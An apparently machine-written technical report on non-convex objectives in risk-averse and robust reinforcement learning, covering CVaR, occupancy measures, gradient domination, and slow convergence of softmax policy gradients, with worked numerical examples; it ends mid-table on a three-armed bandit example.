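# Non-convex objectives in risk-averse and robust reinforcement learning, and what convergence to a stationary point guarantees

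## What is being optimised, and what would convexity guarantee?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. An agent acts, observes what happens, receives a reward or penalty, and adjusts its behaviour. The standard objective is to make the average result as good as possible. Some researchers use a more cautious objective, either a measure of risk that concentrates on the worst outcomes or the agent's performance under the least favourable of several models of its surroundings. Many algorithms for both standard and cautious objectives use gradient descent. They describe the agent's behaviour by a list of numbers and repeatedly shift those numbers a little in the direction that lowers the objective fastest. How good the result is depends on the shape of the objective, and a convex shape is the most favourable.

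### Markov decision processes and policies

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a probability P(s′|s, a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, a cost c(s, a) between 0 and 1, a discount factor γ with 0 ≤ γ < 1, and a distribution over starting states. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradient Search* (Prashanth and Fu, 2022) gives the example of a machine that wears out. The state is the machine's condition, from 1 (perfect) to n, and a worse machine costs more to run. In each period the owner either does nothing, so that the machine stays as it is or deteriorates at random, or pays a fixed price for a new one. Under mild assumptions, the cheapest rule on average is to replace the machine once its condition reaches a certain threshold.

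A rule of this kind is a policy, written π. In general a policy gives a probability π(a|s) to each action in each state, so it may randomise. A time-invariant policy uses the same probabilities at every step. (The literature says "stationary policy", which has nothing to do with the stationary points defined below.) Following a policy produces a random sequence of states and actions, and with it a random discounted total cost:

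Z = c(s₀, a₀) + γ c(s₁, a₁) + γ² c(s₂, a₂) + …

Since each cost is at most 1, Z is at most 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9. The ordinary, risk-neutral objective is the expectation J(π) = E[Z].

Gradient descent needs the policy as a list of numbers θ. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, study two ways of supplying one. In the direct parameterisation the numbers are the action probabilities themselves, θ(s, a) = π(a|s), so they must be non-negative and sum to one in each state. An update that breaks these constraints needs a correction back to the nearest allowed point. The softmax parameterisation has no constraints. It gives each state-action pair a score θ(s, a), which can be any real number, and sets

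π(a|s) = exp(θ(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(θ(s, b)).

With two actions, softmax turns scores of 0 and 0 into probabilities of 0.5 each, and scores of 2 and 0 into about 0.88 and 0.12. Both schemes can describe randomising policies, but softmax can only approach a policy that always takes the same action, as the gap between scores grows without bound.

### Convex functions and stationary points

A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. The direct policies form such a set, because averaging two tables of probabilities gives another table of probabilities. A function f on a convex set is convex if its graph never rises above its chords: for all points x and y in the set and every λ between 0 and 1,

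f((1 − λ)x + λy) ≤ (1 − λ)f(x) + λf(y).

A local minimum is a point x at which f is no larger than at any allowed point close by. A global minimum is no larger than anywhere in the set. For a convex function the two coincide, and the proof, which Bubeck (2014), in *Convex Optimization*, gives in two lines, needs only the chord inequality. Let x be a local minimum and y any other allowed point. For a small enough positive λ, the point (1 − λ)x + λy is close to x, so

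f(x) ≤ f((1 − λ)x + λy) ≤ (1 − λ)f(x) + λf(y).

Subtracting (1 − λ)f(x) from both ends leaves λf(x) ≤ λf(y), so f(x) ≤ f(y). Since y was arbitrary, x is a global minimum.

Without convexity, the argument fails at the second inequality. For example, f(x) = 3x⁴ − 4x³ − 12x² has a local minimum at x = −1, where its value is −5, and its global minimum at x = 2, where its value is −32. The function is not convex because its value at x = 0 is 0, which is above the chord joining the two minima, at −14. If gradient descent starts to the left of 0 and takes small steps, it converges to the local minimum at −1.

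Gradient descent uses only the slope of the objective, so the most it can be expected to find is a stationary point, from which no allowed direction lowers the objective to first order. Without constraints, this means the gradient is zero. On a convex set, it means that ∇f(x)·(y − x) ≥ 0 for every allowed y. The difference matters for direct policies because many of them lie on the boundary of their set, where a point can be stationary even though the gradient is not zero. For example, f(θ) = θ has a slope of 1 everywhere on the interval from 0 to 1, but θ = 0 is stationary (and optimal) because θ can only increase from there, which raises f.

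Every local minimum of a differentiable function is stationary, but the converse is false. The function x³ has zero derivative at 0 but no minimum there. A function of two variables can also have saddle points, which are stationary points from which the function rises in some directions and falls in others. A standard example, also used by Udell (2025) in *Optimality conditions and convexity*, is x₁² − x₂² at the origin, where the gradient is zero but the function rises along the first axis and falls along the second.

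Convexity rules out all these cases. A differentiable convex function lies on or above each of its tangents, so f(y) ≥ f(x) + ∇f(x)·(y − x) for all allowed x and y. If x is stationary, the last term is never negative, so x is a global minimum. The inequality also bounds the error when a search stops early. If the largest value of ∇f(x)·(x − y) over the allowed points y is ε, then f(x) exceeds the minimum by at most ε. Theorems about gradient methods usually guarantee an "ε-stationary" point, where some such measure of first-order improvement is at most ε. If the objective were convex in the direct parameters, that guarantee, with this measure, would put the policy's objective value within ε of the minimum, wherever the search started.

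### Risk-averse objectives

A good average outcome can still include rare disasters. Prashanth and Fu give the example of a commuter with an important early meeting, who may prefer a route that is slower on average but unlikely to bring a huge delay. The same reasoning applies wherever a single failure is bad enough that good performance at other times does not make up for it.

Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, is a common way to express this preference, and *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) describes it as widely used for learning under rare but high-impact losses. CVaR at level α is the average cost over the worst fraction α of outcomes. At α = 1 it is the ordinary mean, and as α shrinks towards 0 it approaches the largest possible cost. Some invented numbers for the commuter show what it does to a decision:

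| Route | Minutes (probability) | Average | CVaR, α = 0.1 | CVaR, α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 20 (0.90), 30 (0.08), 120 (0.02) | 22.8 | 48 | 66 |
| Back roads | 28 (0.90), 35 (0.10) | 28.7 | 35 | 35 |

The highway is better on average but worse at both levels of CVaR. Its entry of 66 is the average delay in minutes over the worst 5% of days. These are the 2% of days with a 120-minute delay and a further 3% drawn from the days with a 30-minute delay: (0.02 × 120 + 0.03 × 30)/0.05 = 66.

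There is a formula that does this without sorting the outcomes first. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, introduced it for choosing investment portfolios. In the notation used here it is

CVaRα(Z) = min over t of { t + E[(Z − t)₊]/α },

where (Z − t)₊ is the excess of Z over the threshold t, or zero if there is none. Raising t by one unit adds 1 to the first term and takes P(Z > t)/α off the second. The expression therefore falls as long as more than a fraction α of the probability lies above t, and rises once less than α does. The best t is the point where the worst fraction begins. For the highway at α = 0.05, t = 20 gives 76, t = 30 gives 30 + (0.02 × 90)/0.05 = 66, and t = 120 gives 120, so the minimum is at t = 30.

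A simpler definition, "the expected cost given that it reaches the threshold", gives 48 here, which is wrong because the average includes all the 30-minute days as well as the 120-minute ones. Rockafellar and Uryasev avoided this problem in 1999 by assuming that the distribution has no jumps. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* extends the theory to discrete outcomes, which a finite decision process with fixed-length episodes produces.

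### Static and nested risk

In a process with many steps there is a further choice: when to apply the risk measure. Static risk applies it once, to the total cost Z. Nested risk applies it again at every step to everything that lies ahead. Huang, Leqi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Convergence and Optimality of Policy Gradient for Markov Coherent Risk*, write the nested objective, for a risk measure ρ and costs that depend only on the state, as

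c(s₀) + γρ(c(s₁) + γρ(c(s₂) + …)).

Static and nested CVaR can differ widely. Suppose there are two steps without discounting, each of which independently costs 10 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise, and let α = 0.1. The total is 20 with probability 0.01 and 10 with probability 0.18, so the static CVaR is (0.01 × 20 + 0.09 × 10)/0.1 = 11. The nested value is computed backwards from the last step. The CVaR of the second step alone is 10. Adding that to the first step's cost and taking CVaR again gives 20, a total that occurs with probability only 0.01. According to Huang and colleagues, static and nested risk agree in general only for the average and the maximum.

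Static risk is easier to interpret, because a commuter can describe the worst 5% of whole journeys. But the best policy may depend on the past. If the first leg of a journey went badly, the day may already be among the worst 5%, and the best choice for the second leg may differ from the best choice after a quick start. *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) shows that, for the class of static risk measures it treats, the policy needs to depend only on the current state and the cost accumulated so far.

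Nested risk avoids the extra memory and brings time consistency. *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026) defines time consistency to mean that if two cost streams are equal now, and the first is no riskier than the second from the next step onwards, then the first is no riskier today. An algorithm can then work backwards from the end, one step at a time, as in ordinary dynamic programming. *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (2025) applies risk aversion to training on human preferences. It chooses nested risk for this reason, though it describes it as the more conservative form.

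The drawback is that a nested value is harder to interpret. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) points out that it does not depend only on the distribution of the total cost. In the two-step example, if a single draw at the first step settled both costs, the total would have the same distribution, but the nested value would drop from 20 to 11.

### Robust objectives

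CVaR deals with bad luck in a process whose probabilities are known. Robust planning deals with ignorance of the probabilities themselves. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) starts from an uncertainty set: all the transition probabilities that are plausible given the data, for example all those within a certain distance of an estimate. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) lets the costs vary as well, so that the set U contains pairs (c, P) of a cost function and a transition model. If J(π; c, P) is the expected total cost of policy π under one such pair, the robust problem is

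minimise over π: max over (c, P) in U of J(π; c, P).

If the true model belongs to U, this maximum is an upper bound on the policy's expected cost, and the robust policy minimises that bound. How freely the worst-case model can vary from state to state strongly affects how hard the robust policy is to compute. In a "rectangular" set, it can vary independently in each state.

In one period of the machine problem, a breakdown costs 1 and a replacement costs 0.12. If the best estimate of the breakdown probability is 0.10, doing nothing is cheaper on average. If the data are consistent with any probability from 0.05 to 0.15, doing nothing could cost as much as 0.15 on average, so the robust choice is to replace. If the true probability is 0.05, replacing costs the owner 0.07 more on average than doing nothing.

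The maximum here is taken over models, not individual outcomes, so the objective still averages over chance within each model. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) use the title term for problems of this type and contrast them with classical robust optimisation, which guards against the single worst outcome and can be too conservative in practice. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* considers an intermediate objective, which computes the expected return under each possible model and then applies a risk measure across the models.

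CVaR can also be written as a worst case. It is the largest expected cost that reweighting the outcomes can produce when no outcome's probability may grow by more than a factor of 1/α. For the highway at α = 0.05, that factor is 20. The worst reweighting raises the probability of a 120-minute journey from 0.02 to 0.40, and gives 0.60 to the 30-minute journey and zero to the 20-minute journey. The mean is again 66 minutes. Kuhn and colleagues describe a similar link to worst-case expectations for coherent risk measures, the wider family that includes CVaR.

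### Differences in notation

The symbol α is easy to misread because its meaning varies between papers. In this report, as in Huang and colleagues, α is the size of the tail, so α = 0.05 selects the worst 5%. Prashanth and Fu use α for the complement, so they call the same quantity CVaR at level 0.95. Rockafellar and Uryasev also use 0.95 for the worst 5%, but they call the level β and use α for the threshold t.

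Many papers also maximise rewards instead of minimising costs. Setting the cost to 1 − r for a reward r between 0 and 1 turns a discounted total reward R into a total cost of 1/(1 − γ) − R. The gap between two policies' averages stays the same size, but concave functions become convex, the lower tail becomes the upper tail, and a maximum over policies of a minimum over models becomes a minimum over policies of a maximum over models. Huang and colleagues mix the two conventions in a single paper, where they minimise costs and average over the highest ones but describe CVaR as the mean of the lower quantile when reviewing earlier work.

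## If the ordinary average-cost objective is non-convex too, why can gradient descent still find the best policy?

The ordinary objective J(π) is not convex in the action probabilities, because the probability of completing a sequence of decisions is the product of the probabilities of the separate steps. Agarwal and colleagues prove the non-convexity with a small example that covers both the direct and the softmax parameterisation. For direct policies, though, every stationary point of J is optimal as long as the process can start in every state, so gradient descent can still approach the best policy. Convergence can be slow.

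### Two decisions in sequence

Suppose an agent has to choose correctly twice in a row. In state 1 it makes the right choice with probability x and moves on to state 2, where it makes the right choice with probability y. A wrong choice in either state ends the episode. Failure costs 1, success costs nothing, and there is no discounting, so the expected cost is 1 − xy. The constant affects neither the slopes nor the ranking of policies, which leaves

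f(x, y) = −xy, with x and y between 0 and 1.

With y fixed, f is a straight line in x, and with x fixed, it is a straight line in y. The non-convexity appears only when both change. The gradient is (−y, −x), and the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, has rows (0, −1) and (−1, 0). Its eigenvalues are 1 and −1, whereas the Hessian of a convex function has no negative eigenvalue. Along the diagonal x = y, the function is −x², which bends downwards. Halfway between (0, 0) and (1, 1), its value is −0.25, above the chord's −0.5.

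At (0, 0) both partial derivatives are zero, so this policy is stationary. Correcting one decision does not lower the cost while the other is still wrong. The policy is also the worst possible, because it never succeeds. Other policies never succeed either, such as x = 0 with y = 0.5, but there a small increase in x lowers the cost. Gradient descent that starts exactly at (0, 0) never moves. If it starts at x = y = 0.001 with a step size of 0.1, each step multiplies both probabilities by 1.1, and it reaches (1, 1) after 73 steps.

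Now let the episode start in state 2 with a small probability μ, and in state 1 otherwise. The cost becomes

f(x, y) = −(1 − μ)xy − μy.

The slope in y is −(1 − μ)x − μ, which is at most −μ, so a stationary point must have y = 1. When y = 1, the slope in x is −(1 − μ), so x must also be 1. This rules out the bad stationary point, but the function is still not convex because the off-diagonal entries of its Hessian are now −(1 − μ).

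The change of starting distribution did not alter the best policy, and this is true in general. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 1959 theorem of Bellman and Dreyfus that a single policy is optimal from every starting state. A designer can therefore search from widely spread starting states and then use the resulting policy from the ordinary starting state. This requires control over where episodes begin. Bhandari and Russo (2019), in *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods*, assume a simulator that can restart the process in all the important parts of the state space.

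### The convex problem underneath

A change of variables explains why there are no other bad stationary points. The occupancy measure of a policy, λ_π(s, a), is the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action a in state s:

λ_π(s, a) = P(s₀ = s, a₀ = a) + γ P(s₁ = s, a₁ = a) + γ² P(s₂ = s, a₂ = a) + …

(Many authors multiply this by 1 − γ so that the entries sum to one.) Since every such visit costs c(s, a),

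J(π) = Σ_{s,a} λ_π(s, a) c(s, a),

which is linear in the occupancy measure. The possible occupancy measures also form a convex set. A table of non-negative numbers λ(s, a) belongs to some policy exactly when, for every state s′,

Σ_a λ(s′, a) = μ(s′) + γ Σ_{s,a} P(s′|s, a) λ(s, a),

where μ is the starting distribution. The left side counts visits to s′, and the right side counts starts there plus discounted arrivals. Because these equations are linear, a weighted average of two solutions is another solution. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the set as the convex hull of finitely many points, the occupancy measures of the policies that never randomise. Minimising J over it is a linear programme. To get back to a policy, divide λ(s, a) by the total for state s; in a state that the agent never visits, any probabilities will do. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement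 learning* (2026) uses the term "hidden convexity" for problems that become convex under an invertible but non-linear change of variables like this one.

In the two-decision example, let u be the probability of reaching state 2 and w the probability of success. When every episode starts in state 1, u = x and w = xy. The square of policies becomes the triangle 0 ≤ w ≤ u ≤ 1, and the cost is −w. Averaging the policies (0, 0) and (1, 1) gives a success rate of 0.25, but averaging their occupancy measures gives 0.5. The agent can achieve a success rate of 0.5 by tossing a coin before the episode to choose which of the two policies to follow throughout, or by following the single policy (0.5, 1).

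The triangle also shows why gradient descent gets stuck at (0, 0). The cost falls steadily along the straight line from that policy's corner, u = w = 0, to the best corner, u = w = 1. But each point (t, t) on the line with t > 0 corresponds to the policy x = t, y = 1, however small t is. Moving along the line would therefore require y to jump from 0 to 1, and gradient descent makes only small changes. This jump arises because y = w/u is undefined when the agent never reaches state 2. If some episodes start in state 2, u is at least μ, so a small change in occupancy measure corresponds to a small change in policy.

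### From a small slope to a small optimality gap

A stronger statement covers policies that are only nearly stationary. Let V^π(s) be the expected discounted cost of following π from state s, and Q^π(s, a) the cost of taking action a there once and following π afterwards. Write λ_π(s) for the total of λ_π(s, a) over the actions, and λ*(s) for the same quantity under an optimal policy π*. The performance difference lemma, which Agarwal and colleagues credit to Kakade and Langford, gives the optimality gap exactly:

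J(π) − J(π*) = Σ_s λ*(s) Σ_a π*(a|s) [V^π(s) − Q^π(s, a)].

To see why, suppose an agent follows π* for t steps and π after that. If it follows π* for one more step, Q^π(s, a) replaces V^π(s), where s is the state reached after t steps and a is drawn from π*. The sum of these changes over all t is the total difference in performance between π and π*.

The gradient contains the same quantities, with different weights. For direct policies, the derivative of J with respect to π(a|s) is λ_π(s) Q^π(s, a). Let G(π), the first-order gap, be the largest value of ∇J(π)·(π − π′) over all policies π′. This is the measure of first-order improvement that bounds the error for a convex function. Since π′ can choose the cheapest action in each state independently,

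G(π) = Σ_s λ_π(s) [V^π(s) − min_a Q^π(s, a)].

No bracket here is negative, because V^π(s) is an average of the Q^π(s, a). The lemma's inner sum is at most the same bracket, so

J(π) − J(π*) ≤ Σ_s λ*(s) [V^π(s) − min_a Q^π(s, a)] ≤ max_s [λ*(s)/λ_π(s)] · G(π).

It remains to bound the ratio. The discounted number of visits to a state cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), and it is at least the probability μ(s) of starting there. Therefore

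J(π) − J(π*) ≤ D · G(π), with D = 1/((1 − γ) min_s μ(s)).

This inequality is called gradient domination, and *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* uses this form of the constant. If G(π) is zero, π is optimal. A convex function satisfies the same inequality with D = 1, so non-convexity makes the constant larger. Agarwal and colleagues' bound is sharper because it depends only on the states that the optimal policy visits.

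The proof relies on the freedom to set the probabilities in each state separately. Bhandari and Russo show what can happen without it, using an example with two states, left and right. Staying left costs 1 per period, staying right costs nothing, and moving either way costs 2. For any discount factor γ above 1/2, the best policy always chooses right. Now suppose the agent must choose right with the same probability θ in both states. This restricted class still contains the best policy, at θ = 1, but θ = 0 is a local minimum. With γ = 0.9 and an even chance of starting in either state, the expected discounted cost is 10.5 at θ = 0 and 1 at θ = 1, and gradient descent from any θ below about 0.32 ends at θ = 0.

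Giving each state its own probability would remove the trap. When the current policy always goes left, an agent already on the right can lower its total cost from 11 to 9.9 by staying there for a period, while an agent on the left does better to stay left. The improved policy therefore treats the two states differently, which a single θ cannot express. Bhandari and Russo call the missing property closure under policy improvement. A class has this property if, for every policy in it, the class also contains the policy that makes the best choice for one period, assuming the old policy is followed afterwards. They prove that if the class is closed and the one-period problem has no bad stationary points, the long-run problem has none either. If a flexible class such as a neural network satisfies closure only up to a small error, the excess cost of a stationary point is at most a multiple of that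 error.

### Objectives that are convex in the occupancy measure

The change of variables does not require the cost to be linear. In *Variational Policy Gradient Method for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*, Zhang, Koppel and colleagues (2020) consider objectives F(λ_π) where F is convex (concave in the paper, because they maximise). For example, an agent exploring without any reward can maximise the entropy of its state visits, which spreads them as evenly as possible, and an agent imitating an expert can minimise the divergence between its visits and the expert's. Constraints can be included as convex penalties. Such objectives are not sums of per-step costs, so the usual value functions and dynamic programming are not available.

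Gradient domination survives all the same. Take the partial derivatives of F at the current occupancy measure, c̃ = ∇F(λ_π), and treat them as an ordinary table of costs. By the chain rule, the gradient of F(λ_π) is the ordinary policy gradient for c̃, with c̃ held fixed. Barakat, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Scalable General Utility Reinforcement Learning*, build their algorithm on this identity and call the table a pseudo-reward. Since a convex function lies above its tangents,

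F(λ_π) − F(λ*) ≤ Σ_{s,a} c̃(s, a) [λ_π(s, a) − λ*(s, a)].

The right side is the difference in ordinary cost between π and π* when the costs are c̃. The proof in the last section also bounds this difference by D · G(π), with the same constant as before, because it doesn't require π* to be optimal.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the optimality gap of their gradient method shrinks as 1/t after t steps, improving on the 1/√t rate then known for ordinary costs with direct policies. When F is strongly convex, the gap shrinks exponentially. Another approach, which Barakat and colleagues attribute to Zahavy and colleagues (2021), turns the problem into a game between the policy and a changing cost table, so standard algorithms for ordinary costs can solve it. *Stochastic Optimization under Hidden Convexity* (2024) treats these problems as one case of a wider class. It notes that working directly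 in the convex variables is difficult in practice because an agent can control its occupancy measure only by changing its policy.

F must be convex here. Without convexity, Barakat and colleagues guarantee only an approximate stationary point. Gradient domination can also fail for risk-averse objectives and for worst cases over several transition models. Yu and Ying (2023), in *On the Global Convergence of Risk-Averse Natural Policy Gradient Methods*, establish a global guarantee for one class of risk-averse objectives.

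### How much the constant allows

A guarantee with a finite constant can still be too weak to use. With γ = 0.99 and a thousand equally likely starting states, min μ = 0.001 and D = 1/(0.01 × 0.001) = 100,000. If a search stops when the first-order gap G(π) is 0.001, the theorem bounds the optimality gap by 100. Every policy already meets that bound, because total cost cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 100. To guarantee an optimality gap of at most 1, the search would have to reduce G(π) to 0.00001.

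A process with only two states comes within 1% of this constant, so its large size is not an artefact of the proof. Let γ = 0.99, and let the process start in state B with probability 0.001 and in state A otherwise. In A, the agent can stay or go to B, and either choice costs 1. In B, it can stay at no cost or go back to A at a cost of 1.

| | Always stay in A, always leave B | Go to B, then rest |
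|---|---|---|
| Cost from A | 100 | 1 |
| Cost from B | 100 | 0 |
| Average over starting states | 100 | 0.999 |

Under the bad policy, going to B doesn't help, because the agent would immediately leave again, for a total cost of 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100, the same as staying. Resting once in B saves 1, but the agent is in B only when it starts there, so the first-order gap is 0.001 × 1 = 0.001. The optimality gap is about 99. Gradient descent would eventually leave this policy, because the slope in B is not zero and resting more often in B creates a slope in A. But a search that stops once the first-order gap falls to 0.001 could return a policy with about a hundred times the cost of the best one.

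A better starting distribution reduces the constant. In the bound of Agarwal and colleagues, 1/min μ becomes the largest ratio between the optimal policy's share of visits to a state and the probability of starting there. That ratio is small if the agent often starts in the states that the optimal policy visits often, but a designer seldom knows which states those are. One exception is optimal stopping, where an agent watches a stream of offers and decides when to accept one. Bhandari and Russo draw the starting states from the long-run distribution of the process when the agent never accepts. Their coefficient for the starting distribution is then at most 1, however rare some states may be.

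The number of steps also grows quickly with the horizon. For projected gradient descent on direct policies, Agarwal and colleagues prove that

64γ|S||A| / ((1 − γ)⁶ε²)

steps, times the square of the ratio just described, are enough for an optimality gap of ε. Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. With a thousand states, two actions, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, this comes to more than 10¹⁷ steps even if the ratio is 1. It is an upper bound, and the actual search may be far quicker. The guarantee also applies to the best policy found along the way, which need not be the last, so someone has to evaluate the candidates.

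### Exponentially flat regions

If the process always starts in the same state, min μ is zero and D is infinite. Agarwal and colleagues show that the gradient can then be tiny even when the policy is far from the best one. Their example is a chain of H + 2 states with a discount factor of H/(H + 1). Each state has four actions, and the agent collects a reward only at the far end, after choosing the right action in state after state. If a policy gives every action some probability but the right action less than 1/4 in each state, then for long chains the norm of the gradient is at most (1/3)^(H/4), and so are the norms of many higher derivatives. Yet the policy falls short of the best one by roughly (H + 1)/8 or more. At H = 600, the norm of the gradient is below 10⁻⁷¹, while the shortfall is at least 75.

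The higher derivatives matter because some algorithms use curvature to escape saddle points, and here the curvature is negligible too. The calculation also assumes exact gradients. An agent that estimates the gradient from experience would almost never reach the reward, so its estimate would usually be exactly zero. Algorithms that explore systematically solve the chain in a number of steps polynomial in its size, so the difficulty is specific to methods that accept a policy because its gradient is small. If the agent were equally likely to start in each of the 602 states, D would be 601 × 602, or about 360,000, which is large but no longer exponential in the length of the chain.

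### Slow progress with softmax policies

Spreading the starting states does not rescue the softmax parameterisation, which is the more common one in practice. Its derivatives contain an extra factor:

∂J/∂θ(s, a) = λ_π(s) π(a|s) [Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)].

When the best action has a probability of one in a million, the objective's slope with respect to that action's score is a million times smaller than its slope with respect to the probability. A small gradient in the scores therefore does not imply a small first-order gap G(π). Bhandari and Russo note that, except in degenerate cases, the softmax objective has no stationary points, because the optimum lies at infinite scores. Gradient descent therefore has no bad stationary point to converge to, but its progress nearly stops in large regions.

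Agarwal and colleagues prove that softmax gradient descent with a small enough step size converges to the optimum if every state has a positive starting probability. They give no rate, and conjecture that it is exponentially slow in quantities such as the number of states. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, confirm this with a process that has at most three actions per state. Every state is equally likely as a start, the initial policy gives all actions equal probability, and the gradients are exact. For γ above 0.96 and enough states, gradient descent with step size η still needs at least

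(c₁/η) · |S|^(2^(c₂/(1 − γ)))

steps to bring the average optimality gap down to 0.07, where c₁ and c₂ are fixed positive constants and rewards lie between −1 and 1. The horizon 1/(1 − γ) appears in an exponent of an exponent.

The process is again a chain. Until the policy in the earlier states is nearly right, the action that will eventually be best in a later state looks inferior. Its probability shrinks, and so does the slope needed to raise it later. In the construction of Li and colleagues, each state needs at least about as many steps as the state two before it, raised to the power 1.5. Ignoring constants, if one state needs 1,000 steps, the state two further along needs at least about 32,000, the next at that spacing 5.6 million, and the one after that 13 billion.

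The same flatness limits what hidden convexity can guarantee for softmax policies. *On the Convergence and Sample Efficiency of Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient Method* (2021) observes that the scores are not even an invertible function of the occupancy measure, since adding a constant to all the scores in a state leaves the policy unchanged. Barakat and colleagues require only a local inverse whose steepness never exceeds a fixed limit, and use it to prove that the last policy of the search is close to optimal. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) uses a related condition to do the same for exploration under constraints. But the inverse becomes arbitrarily steep as an action's probability approaches zero, so the condition can hold only while all the probabilities stay above some fixed positive level, which they do not in the slow cases of Li and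 colleagues.

Two changes to the algorithm help. The first adds a penalty that grows without limit as any action's probability approaches zero. Agarwal and colleagues show that, at a nearly stationary point of the penalised objective, every action that would improve the policy has a probability of at least 1/(2|A|), and they obtain a polynomial bound on the number of steps. The second uses the natural policy gradient, which rescales the gradient to cancel the factors λ_π(s) and π(a|s). With exact gradients it needs at most 2/((1 − γ)²ε) steps, or 20,000 for γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, regardless of the number of states or the starting distribution. Li and colleagues caution that a better upper bound alone does not prove that an algorithm is faster, but their lower bound proves that plain softmax gradient descent really is that slow on their chain.

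## Why does risk aversion create bad local optima?

The expected-cost objective is non-convex only when a policy makes several decisions in sequence, but a CVaR objective can be non-convex with a single decision. CVaR is convex when costs are averaged but concave when their probability distributions are mixed, and a randomised policy mixes distributions. CVaR can therefore rise before it falls as the policy shifts probability from one action to a better one, so gradient descent can get stuck on the worse action.

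### Splitting a cost and tossing a coin

Let X and Y be two random costs. A person can bear half of each, which totals (X + Y)/2, or toss a fair coin and bear one of them in full. *An axiomatic foundation for optimized certainty equivalents* (Blier-Wong, Lauzier and Van Oosten, 2026) calls the first an outcome mixture and the second a probabilistic mixture. An investor who divides money between two funds creates an outcome mixture. A randomising policy creates a probabilistic mixture, because the agent takes only one of the actions and bears its whole cost.

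The two have the same mean, but their risks differ. Çavuş and Ruszczyński (2012), in *Risk-Averse Control of Undiscounted Transient Markov Models*, list the four conditions that make a risk measure ρ coherent. A cost that is never lower is never less risky. Adding a fixed amount to the cost adds the same amount to the risk, and multiplying the cost by a positive number multiplies the risk by that number. Finally, ρ is convex in outcomes: for every w between 0 and 1,

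ρ(wX + (1 − w)Y) ≤ wρ(X) + (1 − w)ρ(Y).

The last condition means that diversification never hurts. For CVaR it follows from the threshold formula, CVaRα(Z) = min over t of { t + E[(Z − t)₊]/α }. If t is the best threshold for X and s the best for Y, then wt + (1 − w)s is a candidate threshold for the split cost wX + (1 − w)Y. The split cost's excess over this threshold is at most the weighted average of the two separate excesses, so its CVaR is at most the weighted average of the two CVaRs.

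Now keep the possible costs fixed and vary their probabilities, p. For a fixed threshold, the expression

h_t(p) = t + E_p[(Z − t)₊]/α

is linear in p, because an expectation is a sum of probabilities multiplied by values. A coin that selects the distribution p₁ with probability w and p₂ otherwise therefore has

CVaR(wp₁ + (1 − w)p₂) = min_t { w h_t(p₁) + (1 − w) h_t(p₂) } ≥ w min_t h_t(p₁) + (1 − w) min_t h_t(p₂).

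The right side is the weighted average of the two CVaRs. It can be smaller than the left because it uses the best threshold for each distribution, whereas the left uses one threshold for the whole mixture. CVaR is therefore concave in probabilistic mixtures.

In a one-state problem, the policies form a polytope, a flat-sided region whose corners are the policies that always take the same action. A concave function on a polytope attains its minimum at a corner, so the best policy doesn't need to randomise. But the function can rise in every direction away from one corner even when another corner is lower.

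### Two arms with a hump between them

Suppose a bandit, which is a problem with only one state, has two actions, called arms. Arm A always has a cost of 0.5, while arm B has a cost of 1 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise. At α = 0.5, CVaR is the average cost over the worst half of outcomes. A's mean and CVaR are both 0.5. B is better on both measures. Its mean is 0.2, and its worst half consists of the 20% of cases with a cost of 1 and another 30% with a cost of 0, so its CVaR is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4.

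If the agent plays B with probability θ, the cost is 1 with probability 0.2θ, 0.5 with probability 1 − θ, and 0 with probability 0.8θ. As long as θ is at most 0.625, the costs of 1 and 0.5 are enough to fill the worst half, and

CVaR = [0.2θ + 0.5(0.5 − 0.2θ)]/0.5 = 0.5 + 0.2θ.

Beyond that point, some of B's zero costs fall into the worst half as well, and

CVaR = [0.2θ + 0.5(1 − θ)]/0.5 = 1 − 0.6θ.

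The objective climbs from 0.5 at A to a peak of 0.625 and then falls to 0.4 at B. A softmax policy with equal scores starts at θ = 0.5, where the slope is 0.2, so gradient descent lowers θ and ends at A. It does the same from any starting point below 0.625. (Huang and colleagues also use a bandit to exhibit a bad stationary policy.)

B's advantage is its zero costs, but at θ = 0.5 they all fall outside the worst half. Playing B slightly more often replaces some costs of 0.5 with costs of 1, which raise the average cost of the worst half, and others with costs of 0, which don't lower it. B's successes start to lower that average only when the policy already chooses B most of the time.

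The remedies for the ordinary objective don't help here. There is only one state, so spreading out the starting states changes nothing. Gradient domination also fails, because the first-order gap at A is zero while the optimality gap is 0.1. If the agent could bear half of A's cost and half of B's, its CVaR would be 0.45, halfway between the arms, but choosing between them by coin toss gives a CVaR of 0.6.

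A third arm can add a third local minimum. Suppose arm C costs 1 with probability 0.04 and costs 0.4 otherwise, so its CVaR is 0.448. The table shows h_t for each arm at three thresholds.

| Threshold t | Arm A | Arm B | Arm C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (best for A) | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.54 |
| 0 (best for B) | 1 | 0.4 | 0.848 |
| 0.4 (best for C) | 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.448 |

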